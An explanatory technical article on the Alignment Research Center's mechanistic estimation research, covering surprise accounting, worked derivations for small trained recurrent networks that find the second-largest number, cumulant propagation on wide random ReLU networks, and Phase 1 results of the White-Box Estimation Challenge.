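Under surprise accounting, a brute-force list of all 256 outputs is no better than having no explanation. The list leaves nothing unexplained, but each entry counts as a separate coincidence, so the total is 256 + 0. However, if a network has memorised unrelated facts and nothing has a lower total than a lookup table, ARC accepts the table as the best explanation available.

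The score depends on what we treat as random. Counting the OR as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. For a neural network, we have to choose a distribution of weights to measure surprise against, and a different choice could change the ranking of two explanations.

### Error against compute

ARC's more recent criterion is how accurately an explanation lets us estimate the network's average behaviour with a given amount of computation. Sampling is the benchmark, and the matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well. Hilton has presented the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability.

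The Alignment Research Center states it for a network M whose output depends on a context c and an input x, where the task is to estimate the average output over x in a given context. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the network's parameters there is a piece of advice about their structure. The advice may be no longer than a constant multiple of the parameters themselves. For every tolerance ε, the estimator must then satisfy three conditions:

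1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² forward passes.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs: E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
3. It is mechanistic.

At a tolerance of 0.01, a derivation for the neuron with weights 3 and 4 can take as long as 10,000 runs, up to a constant factor. Its typical error must be no larger than that of sampling, which is about 0.03.

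The context prevents the advice from just stating the answer. Without it, the advice for this neuron could be "1.99", and the estimator could copy it out. A network with 1,000 parameters and a 30-bit context has about a billion different averages, too many to list in advice of the permitted length, so the advice has to describe something that many of them have in common. The estimator may still be badly wrong in a few contexts, because the error is averaged over all of them.

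If the weights are random, they can serve as the context. There are then no fixed parameters to give advice about, so the advice is empty, and the estimator has to match sampling on average over random networks of that architecture. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, states the average-case principle in this form. A trained network may be very different from a random one, and advice is meant to account for that difference. Winer's best guess is that advice should work like compression, by describing a process or distribution under which the trained weights would be typical.

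Good advice is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version, in which every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that produces the advice in about the same time. The error is then averaged over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts.

ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings. The advice can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but it should not have to include the 49 per cent figure, which has no explanation. The estimator has to check the settings. If it has time for only 512, it treats the rest as evenly split and does slightly better than sampling. ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than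 this will beat sampling by a wide margin on networks with more structure.

The principle has a weakness when events are rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* considers a lock that may open on just one of 10,000 combinations. Guessing that it never opens underestimates the probability by at most 0.0001, which is less than the typical error of sampling with fewer than about 10,000 runs. The principle covers every tolerance, so it eventually rules out this guess. But for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the same guess would fail only at budgets of about 10¹⁸ runs, and no practical comparison with sampling could distinguish it from a real explanation.

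### A case where the criteria disagree

The three criteria can give very different results, as ARC's circuit shows. The table gives the surprise total at each stage, the share of TRUE outputs that the known facts prove, and the best guess those facts support.

| What we know | Total surprise | Share proved TRUE | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 bits | 0% | 50% |
| Final gate is an OR | 107.25 bits | under 1% | 75% |
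| Pattern of NOTs as well | 107.17 bits | under 1% | 78% |
| Opposite gates as well | 23 bits | 100% | 100% |
| List of all outputs | 256 bits | 100% | 100% |

Noticing the OR removes more than half the surprise, but it proves almost nothing, because both halves could still be FALSE on almost every input. It also fails the test of error against compute. The guess of 75 per cent is wrong by 25 points, while sampling gets the exact answer from a single run, since every run returns TRUE.

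Surprise accounting seems to give too much weight to the OR, which accounts for over 60 per cent of the available reduction in surprise but is only a small part of the reason the circuit works. The pattern of NOTs reduces surprise by only 0.08 bits, even though it is essential to the full explanation. This matters for ARC's 2024 suggestion that gradient descent could find explanations by minimising total surprise, because a search that follows immediate improvements could easily miss a step that helps only when combined with the next one.

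Proofs have the opposite fault, because an incomplete explanation gets almost no credit. Measuring an estimate's error against the compute used gives partial credit when the estimate improves, and researchers can do this by experiment, which is largely why ARC adopted the measure. But it scores the estimate, not the reasoning behind it, so excluding sampling depends on the undefined word "mechanistic".

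### Does a person have to be able to follow it?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They define many of these mathematically. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is right, and fruitfulness is the same probability for data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. Co-explanation measures how much better the explanation accounts for the observations together than one at a time. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small change to it would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.

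If we measure complexity in bits, this last quantity is the negative of total surprise. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change can reduce its total surprise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would therefore score many explanations much as ARC would, though they disagree with ARC about whether a person has to understand the result.

In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanations as a means of understanding. A good explanation compresses the observations, but compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original data but doesn't help anyone understand it. Similarly, a full list of a network's matrix multiplications describes its implementation completely but leaves its algorithm unclear. They place the brute-force proof at the level of implementation too. Their programme therefore depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people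 can understand the algorithms that networks learn.

Some philosophers of mathematics also define explanation by its effect on a reader. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos suggest that an explanatory proof directs the reader's attention to the important part, helps them organise old and new information, and avoids overloading their working memory. A derivation with billions of steps would do none of these things.

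ARC does not require a human to read its explanations, which would be in a formal language, might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and would serve as input to an estimation algorithm. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes this as an advantage, because a numerical standard makes the search for explanations easier to automate and does not depend on the skill of whoever inspects the network. It also expresses some doubt, because an explanation becomes whatever improves the estimate, and people have to trust both the formal explanation and the program that checks it.

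ARC's position is reasonable for predicting how often something happens, since an estimate can be accurate even if nobody can follow its derivation. But such an estimate would not give a person the understanding that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want. Their optimism could be justified and ARC might still not get the accurate estimates it needs. For example, the readable account of the Max-of-4 networks is that they attend to larger numbers and copy them. This account does not determine whether a network is right 95 or 99.9 per cent of the time, because that depends on many small errors that may have no readable description.

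## What does a full derivation look like for a small trained network?

To find out how much small errors matter, one has to carry the derivation for a trained network through to a number. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks that seem small enough for this. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks on short sequences. ARC's researchers have derived the accuracy of a 10-parameter network almost exactly and more or less explained a 32-parameter one, but have failed to explain one with 432 parameters.

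### The task and the architecture

All three networks are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.3, 1.9, −0.8, 1.2, the right answer is position 3, counting from 0. The numbers in each sequence are independent standard Gaussians.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read the sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Between steps, a network keeps a list of d numbers, its hidden state h, with one entry for each neuron. For a sequence x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, it computes:

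- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wʰʰhₜ + Wʰⁱxₜ), for t = 0, …, n−1
- scores = Wᵒʰhₙ

The table Wʰⁱ holds the d weights from the input to the neurons, Wʰʰ holds the d² weights from the old state to the new one, and Wᵒʰ holds the nd weights from the final state to the n output scores. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

| Neurons (d) | Sequence length (n) | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
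|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

### Ten parameters

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network's answer depends on Δ, the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. Δ should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. The derivation runs as follows:

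1. **Rescale the neurons.** If we multiply all the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide all the weights out of it by the same number, the network computes exactly the same function. This lets us set the two input weights to +1 and −1.
2. **Read off the signs and sizes.** The rows of Wʰʰ turn out to be (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The first neuron raises the score for position 0 and lowers the score for position 1, and the second neuron does the opposite. If u and v are the neurons' final values, then Δ = Bv − Au for some positive A and B.
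3. **Follow the two steps.** After the first number, the state is (x₀, 0) if x₀ is positive and (0, −x₀) if it is negative. After the second number, u = ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and v = ReLU(rx₀ − x₁) in the positive case. In the negative case, u = ReLU(x₁ − qx₀) and v = ReLU(sx₀ − x₁).
4. **List the linear pieces.** Each combination of neurons that are on gives a simple formula for Δ, and there are six in all.

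| x₀ | x₁ | Neurons on | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above rx₀ | First | A(px₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between px₀ and rx₀ | Both | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Positive | Below px₀ | Second | B(rx₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Above sx₀ | First | A(qx₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between qx₀ and sx₀ | Both | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Negative | Below qx₀ | Second | B(sx₀ − x₁) |

5. **Check the pieces with one neuron on.** The network is always right on these four. In the first row, for example, x₁ is above rx₀, which is at least x₀, which is at least px₀. So x₁ is the larger number, and Δ is negative as it should be. The other three rows work the same way.
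6. **Check the pieces with both neurons on.** These two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The network's answer changes on exactly that line only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal in size. The signs and sizes from step 2 don't guarantee this, so we have to compare the actual numbers. They agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.
7. **Convert the mismatch into an error rate.** In each of these two pieces, the network's boundary is a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048 instead of 1. The angle between the two lines is half of 1/2,048 radians, and the network is wrong on inputs in between. A pair of independent Gaussians is equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that the two wedges occupy. This is (1/2,048)/2π, or about 1 in 13,000.

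The derived error rate is very close to the one ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision. We would expect one error in 13,000 random runs, and more than a third of the time we would see none. A more exact comparison of the coefficients would make the derived error rate correct up to rounding.

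The derivation also shows how to build a perfect network. If p, q, r and s all equal 1, the two middle pieces disappear. Then u = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v = ReLU(x₀ − x₁) whatever the sign of x₀. With output weights of +1 and −1, Δ is 2(x₀ − x₁), which always has the right sign. Two inputs illustrate this:

| | Input 3, 1 | Input −2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first number | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
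| Sums before the second ReLU | (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2) | (2 + 0.5, −2 − 0.5) = (2.5, −2.5) |
| Final state | (0, 2) | (2.5, 0) |
| Scores for positions 0 and 1 | (−2, 2) | (2.5, −2.5) |
| Answer | Position 1, the number 1 | Position 0, the number −2 |

### Forty bits of surprise

ARC also scored this explanation by surprise accounting, which charges it for every check that could have come out differently. Rescaling costs nothing, because it works for any weights, and so does deriving the form of the pieces from the signs and sizes. The charges are:

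- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four entries of Wʰʰ is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four pieces with one neuron on;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two pieces, at 11 bits each.

The calculation leaves almost nothing about the accuracy unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. This is slightly too high because some bits are counted twice. In the pieces with one neuron on, the ratios of the coefficients are p, q, r and s, and the first item already includes the bits for comparing those with 1. Without the repetition, the total is 36 bits.

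The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood, because 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation training applied. Training probably had to bring the coefficients close together to make the network so accurate. This is a reasonable guess, but ARC did not measure the optimisation separately.

### Why listing the pieces stops working

The argument for the 10-parameter network is close to brute force, because it goes through the linear pieces one at a time. This is manageable with six pieces, but each number added to the sequence can split every existing piece into several more.

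We can calculate an upper limit on the number of pieces from the architecture. After one number there are two pieces, for positive and negative x₀. At the second number, each neuron can cut each piece once, which allows up to 6 pieces with two neurons, 10 with four and 34 with sixteen. After a third number, the limit is 140 with four neurons and 8,228 with sixteen. For the 432-parameter network, it is about 9.5 million after four numbers and 6 × 10³² after all ten. The trained network may have far fewer pieces, but the number generally grows exponentially with sequence length.

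This growth makes the explanation fail by both of ARC's measures. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights take up 13,824 bits, and training cannot have applied more bits of optimisation than the weights can hold. If each of a million pieces adds even one bit of surprise, the total is therefore far too high for the explanation to count as full understanding. The explanation is also too slow, because one run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, and sampling would produce a very accurate estimate in the time it takes to examine a million pieces.

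### Thirty-two parameters

ARC considered a complete list inadequate even for the network with four neurons and three inputs. Its researchers used approximate symmetries to replace several calculations with one.

Suppose that p = s, q = r and A = B in the smaller network. Changing the sign of both inputs then swaps the two neurons, which only changes the sign of Δ. The three pieces with negative x₀ are therefore mirror images of the three with positive x₀, and we have to check only half of them. Symmetry can also lower the surprise, but only if establishing it takes fewer bits than the checks it replaces. In a trained network the matching weights are only roughly equal, so each symmetry we assume saves computation but makes the estimate less accurate.

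Jacob Hilton's notes on the 32-parameter network give two estimates of its accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. To compare them with sampling, Hilton added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy copies, so that a method couldn't do well just by being close for one network by chance. By this measure, the estimates are about as efficient as sampling. 1,000 random runs of the original network would typically give its accuracy to within 0.4 of a percentage point.

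This is a much weaker result than the one for ten parameters, where the derivation beat sampling easily. ARC also claims only to "more-or-less" have a full understanding of the network. The analysis still let the researchers build an improved version by hand, which makes about one error in 10,000 sequences instead of one in 67.

### Neurons that remember the maximum

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable job. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen, and their remaining weights are all close to 0, +1 or −1. With the approximations treated as exact, each step computes:

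- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4), where x is the number the network is reading

Let M be the largest number read so far, or 0 if none has been positive. We can prove by induction that the two neurons always add up to M. Before the first step, both neurons and M are 0. Suppose the sum is M at some step and the network reads x. Neuron 2 becomes M, the old maximum, since M is never negative. Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M), which is the increase in the maximum, or 0 if x doesn't exceed M. The new sum is therefore the larger of M and x, which is the new maximum.

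| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Neurons 6 and 7 use this pair. Neuron 7 computes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x), which equals the new maximum minus x. Neuron 6 computes ReLU(neuron 2 − x). Because neuron 2 is one step behind, this equals the maximum with the previous number left out, minus x. After the last row of the table, neuron 7 is 2 − 1 = 1, while neuron 6, which leaves out the 2, is 1 − 1 = 0. The difference means that the number left out, 2, was the largest. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to leave out the number before that.

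These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The zero in the definition of M means that M can't show a negative second-largest number, but only about 1 per cent of sequences have one. ARC's researchers hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy.

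### Where the analysis stops

The formulas cover five of the sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have many sizeable connections, so they don't separate into small groups that can be analysed one at a time. The hand-built network doesn't explain these remaining neurons, because it has 22 neurons and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. It shows one way to do the task well, but the trained network may do it differently.

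The analysis also leaves out the approximation error. Suppose the weights that preserve the running maximum were 0.98 instead of 1. A 2 at the start of the sequence would pass through them nine times and shrink to 2 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.67, so the network could treat a later 1.8 as a new maximum. ARC found that the errors matter more for neurons with more complicated formulas, such as those that depend on several other neurons.

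As a result, the researchers have no adequate estimate of how often the network is right. The Alignment Research Center expects that a solution would need to combine the search for features with the piece-by-piece method it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of it.

### Readers' attempts

Several people tried to explain the network in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One reader fitted a formula to the weighted sums that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 each receive from the previous state. The formula is a·M + b·max(S, 0), where S is the second-largest number so far, and a and b depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. It accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance in the sums (R² = 0.992), but nearer 95 per cent for some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern and had not examined ten of the other neurons.

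ARC's derivation explains much of why the formula fits three of these neurons. Neuron 6 receives a sum equal to the maximum of all the numbers except the latest. That maximum is S if the latest number is the largest (and S is positive), and M otherwise. The same reasoning for neurons 1 and 7 also gives the reader's formula, with a and b always 0 or 1, so the fit and the derivation describe much the same pattern.

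Another reader, Martin Keane, found that almost every ablation badly damaged the network's accuracy, which suggests that an explanation can ignore only a few neurons. The network became 100 per cent accurate when Keane set every input except the two largest to zero. According to Keane, the network seems to store the answer in the angle of its hidden state, which moves along a spiral as the steps pass. The output weights convert this angle into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, helps distinguish whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

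Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Hilton thought Keane was getting close.

Keane's next attempt used the weights more directly. After a large input, the set of active ReLUs was fairly stable, so Keane could treat it as fixed and combine all the later steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. These matrices are simple. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the output scores, and in the opposite order one direction accounts for 87 to 93 per cent.

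However, the formula Keane posted for the final state contains only the two largest numbers. The network makes no mistakes when the other eight are zero, so its errors on ordinary sequences must depend on those eight. An estimate of its accuracy would have to include their effects.

### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling with a mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy. This is demanding because a thousand runs take only about three million multiplications and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 of a percentage point. As with the smaller network, entrants can test a method on noisy copies, so a method that always returns 95.3 per cent would fail. Training new networks from different random starting points provides a better test but takes more computation, and ARC has published five others with the same architecture.

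There is no sign that anyone had done this for a trained network by early December 2026. The contest announced in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026), which opened in June, is for random networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares that problem to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The claim that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general was still a conjecture on 4 December, when *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that a stronger version of it had failed.

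A method that beats sampling numerically would not meet the challenge unless it were also mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run a network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often do better than random sampling but are not mechanistic.

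## Can reasoning from the weights beat running the network?

Nobody has matched sampling on the 432-parameter trained network, but ARC has beaten it on far larger networks with random weights. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a method that estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method reaches a given accuracy with about a thousandth of the arithmetic sampling needs on some networks 256 neurons wide. The saving shrinks as networks get deeper, and sampling does better on deep, narrow ones.

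The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022 as their best candidate for a heuristic estimator. By default, it sets the statistics it doesn't track to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, for wide random networks, this reduces accuracy only slightly on average.

The networks have n neurons in every layer and no constant terms. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps activations at about the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are standard Gaussians. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output over the inputs. Most theory about wide random networks averages over the weights instead, so its results don't depend on which network was drawn.

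### Summarising a layer

Across all possible inputs, a layer's activations follow a joint probability distribution too complicated to write down. Cumulant propagation replaces it with a list of statistics. The first-order cumulants are the means of the n neurons. The second-order cumulants are the covariances, one for each pair of neurons, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. Each triple of neurons has a third-order cumulant, which is the average product of their activations if all three have mean 0. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third order upwards, so these higher cumulants measure how far the layer's distribution is from Gaussian.

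The output of one ReLU is far from Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian input, its variance is 0.341 and its third cumulant is 0.326. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. If it adds n independent ones, each with weight 1/√n, the variance stays at 0.341 while the third cumulant becomes n × (1/√n)³ × 0.326, or 0.326/√n. For 256 neurons that is about 0.02. The sum gets closer to Gaussian as n grows, as the central limit theorem predicts, so the method suits wide networks.

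The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K.
2. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
3. At each table of weights W, update the cumulants exactly. The means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant picks up three factors of W, one for each neuron in the triple, and so on.
4. At each layer of ReLUs, update the cumulants approximately, treating everything above order K as zero.
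5. After the last layer, return the means.

Step 4 is the difficult one, because a ReLU has a kink and cumulants are easiest to calculate for polynomials. Wu and colleagues therefore rewrite the ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For a standard Gaussian z, this gives

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Under a standard Gaussian, each of these polynomials except the constant averages to zero, and no two of them are correlated. The mean of the ReLU is therefore just the constant term, 0.399, which agrees with the formula for a single neuron. Covariances are almost as easy. If z₁ and z₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, then multiplying the two expansions and averaging gives

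Cov(ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)) = 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

The algorithm recalculates the coefficients when a neuron's input has a different mean or variance. A more general formula gives the higher cumulants as a sum over all the ways the neurons' inputs can be linked.

### Two neurons by hand

A small example shows the effect of tracking the covariance. The inputs, a and b, are independent standard Gaussians. One neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(a), and the other computes ReLU((a + b)/√2). The next layer computes their difference, Y, and applies another ReLU. The task is to find the mean of ReLU(Y).

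1. Both neurons receive an input with mean 0 and variance 1, so each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.
2. The means cancel, so Y has mean 0.
3. If the two neurons were independent, the variance of Y would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Its standard deviation would be 0.826, and if Y were also Gaussian, the mean of ReLU(Y) would be 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329.
4. But the neurons share the input a, so their inputs have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.707. The exact covariance of their outputs is 0.2186, which reduces the variance of Y to 0.682 − 2 × 0.2186 = 0.245. The standard deviation is now 0.495 and the estimate is 0.197.

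We can find the true mean using geometry. Because the network has no constant terms, doubling both inputs doubles the output. The mean is therefore the average distance of (a, b) from the origin, which is √(π/2) or 1.253, times the average output over points at distance 1. That second average is sin(π/8)/π, or 0.1218, so the mean is 0.153.

The estimate of 0.197 is still too high because Y is not Gaussian. For three-eighths of all inputs, both neurons are off and Y is exactly 0. Swapping the two neurons only changes the sign of Y, so Y is symmetric and its third cumulant is 0, so a third-cumulant correction changes nothing. The fourth cumulant is 0.138, which lowers the estimate by 0.399 × 0.138/(24 × 0.495³), or 0.019.

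| What the estimate takes into account | Mean of ReLU(Y) |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 |
| Leading term of the covariance (0.25ρ) | 0.229 |
| Exact covariance | 0.197 |
| Fourth cumulant as well | 0.178 |
| True value | 0.153 |

Each addition helps, but none of these estimates is impressive. About 50 random runs would typically match the estimate that uses the exact covariance. A layer of two neurons is too narrow for the central limit theorem to help much.

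### Why a neuron's variance needs separate treatment

For second-order propagation, Wu and colleagues keep only the leading term of the covariance between different neurons. This causes a large error in the two-neuron example, giving 0.229 instead of 0.197. The error is very small in a wide random network, because correlations between different neurons are typically of order 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 that is about 1/16, which makes the second term of the series about 2 per cent of the first.

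This shortcut fails when the two neurons are the same one. A neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself, however wide the network is, so the later terms of the series don't shrink. The leading term alone would put the variance of a ReLU's output at 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27 per cent too low. The next layer adds up n of these variances, all too low, so its own variance would also be too low, and adding neurons would not reduce the error. Higher cumulants have the same problem whenever a neuron appears more than once, as in the third-order cumulant of neurons 5, 5 and 8.

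The algorithm fixes this by expanding powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself. A one-dimensional integral shows that the average of ReLU(z)² is exactly 1/2, and subtracting the squared mean gives the correct variance of 0.341. For the triple 5, 5, 8, the algorithm computes how the square of neuron 5 varies with neuron 8, then converts that into the required cumulant. Wu and colleagues call the cumulants of these powers "power cumulants".

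When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number from the next order up, the sum of the cumulants in which neurons appear in matching pairs. For K = 1, this is the sum of all the variances. Without it, the algorithm would track only means and would have no information about how widely each neuron's input varied.

Both adjustments came from the error analysis. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the squared error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

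### What the theorems guarantee

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get a squared error of ε². Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². The first theorem assumes a fixed number of hidden layers, random Gaussian weights and polynomial activation functions. It guarantees that cumulant propagation can get a squared error of O(ε²), averaged over random networks, in O(n²/ε²) operations, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". This guarantee only matches sampling, and it holds for any tolerance ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n as the width n grows.

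Under the same assumptions, the second theorem guarantees O(n/ε²) operations, which is fewer than sampling needs by a factor of the width. It also requires ε² to be O(1/n²). At width 256, that is roughly the accuracy sampling reaches with 65,536 runs.

The gain depends on how much computation each order takes and how much error remains. Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the squared error to about 1/nᴷ. The basic algorithm stores every cumulant, and updating them at a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. From the third order up, a "factorized" version stores the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller arrays, which gives the same answer with n times fewer operations. The table expresses both computation and accuracy as numbers of network runs, ignoring constant factors and the effect of depth.

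| Highest order tracked | Cost in runs | Runs that sampling needs for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second | n | n² |
| Third, basic | n² | n³ |
| Third, factorized | n | n³ |

The theorem does not guarantee that the basic method beats sampling by a factor of n at every tolerance, although the table seems to suggest it. The order must be a whole number, so a target slightly stricter than the second order can reach requires the third. Sampling then needs just over n² runs, and the basic third-order method takes about as much compute, so it has no advantage. The factorized method takes about as much compute as n runs, so it still beats sampling by a factor of about n.

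The theorems guarantee a good estimate only on average over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network could be poor. The proof does not determine how the constants depend on depth. The theorems also require polynomial activation functions, so neither strictly covers the ReLU networks in the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe that with more work the proofs would extend to general activation functions.

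### Results at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with five random networks for each shape. Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network to find the true averages. They then compared the error of each method with the error of sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, but with eight they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. With one hidden layer, the calculation is exact. The squared error fell with width as the theory predicts, and two other common activation functions gave similar results. In narrow networks the method did poorly, and tracking more cumulants sometimes made it worse.

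Plain random sampling is a fairly weak baseline. When Wu and colleagues tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, it improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. This makes little difference to the comparison with two hidden layers, but with four it could remove much of the advantage of reasoning from the weights. That advantage is also in the amount of arithmetic, not in running time, because small auxiliary calculations take up most of the time in the current software. Wu and colleagues expect a better implementation to fix this.

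### The effect of depth

At a fixed width, the error of cumulant propagation grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the squared error at order K, divided by the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth multiplies this limit by 8 at third order and by 16 at fourth order, while the error of sampling, measured the same way, does not change. Their experiments roughly followed this pattern in deeper networks.

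If the conjecture is right, difficulty depends on the ratio of depth to width. A network with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons should be about as easy as one with 4 layers of 256. A network with 32 layers of 256 neurons has a ratio 8 times as high, so the squared error at third order should be 512 times as large.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC runs with the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd, became a public test of how much network depth matters. When Hilton and colleagues announced it, they acknowledged that ARC's methods break down as depth grows, but were very confident that someone could improve them. They also strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

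### Phase 1: 32 layers of 256 neurons

Entrants wrote a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron. They could use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd, the score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, down to a minimum share. Lower scores are better, so entrants benefit from using less compute as well as from being accurate. Prizes depend on a final run on networks that no entrant has seen.

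The warm-up networks had eight layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32 layers, with the width still at 256. The budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

Sampling did better than cumulant propagation here. According to the organisers, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Most of the detail comes from participants' posts, which report scores on a public set of networks. One of them, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), surveyed 53 forum threads in August 2026 and then extended the survey to 14 later write-ups.

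The table gives some of the reported results, in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Second-order-style chain with fitted corrections | 59 | 10.0 |
| Third order with a compressed fourth order | 27 | 16.5 |
| Sampling in evenly spread directions | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| The same, corrected by a derivation | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| First place after the public rescore (method unpublished) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

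The best documented methods used the same geometry as the two-neuron example. Doubling an input doubles the output, so these methods only need to sample the input's direction and can account for its length with an exact formula. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used a fixed set of very evenly spread directions and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Several other entrants used almost the same set. One proved that, for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no other fixed set of that size with positive weights could do more than 0.024 per cent better.

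This is still sampling in ARC's sense, because it assumes that the directions between the chosen ones behave like their neighbours. Some entrants also derived the means of a middle layer from the weights and compared them with the averages from their own runs. If the averages were too high, the final answer was probably off in a related way, so they adjusted it. One team reduced its squared error by 17.6 per cent this way, using a derivation that would have given a poor answer by itself.

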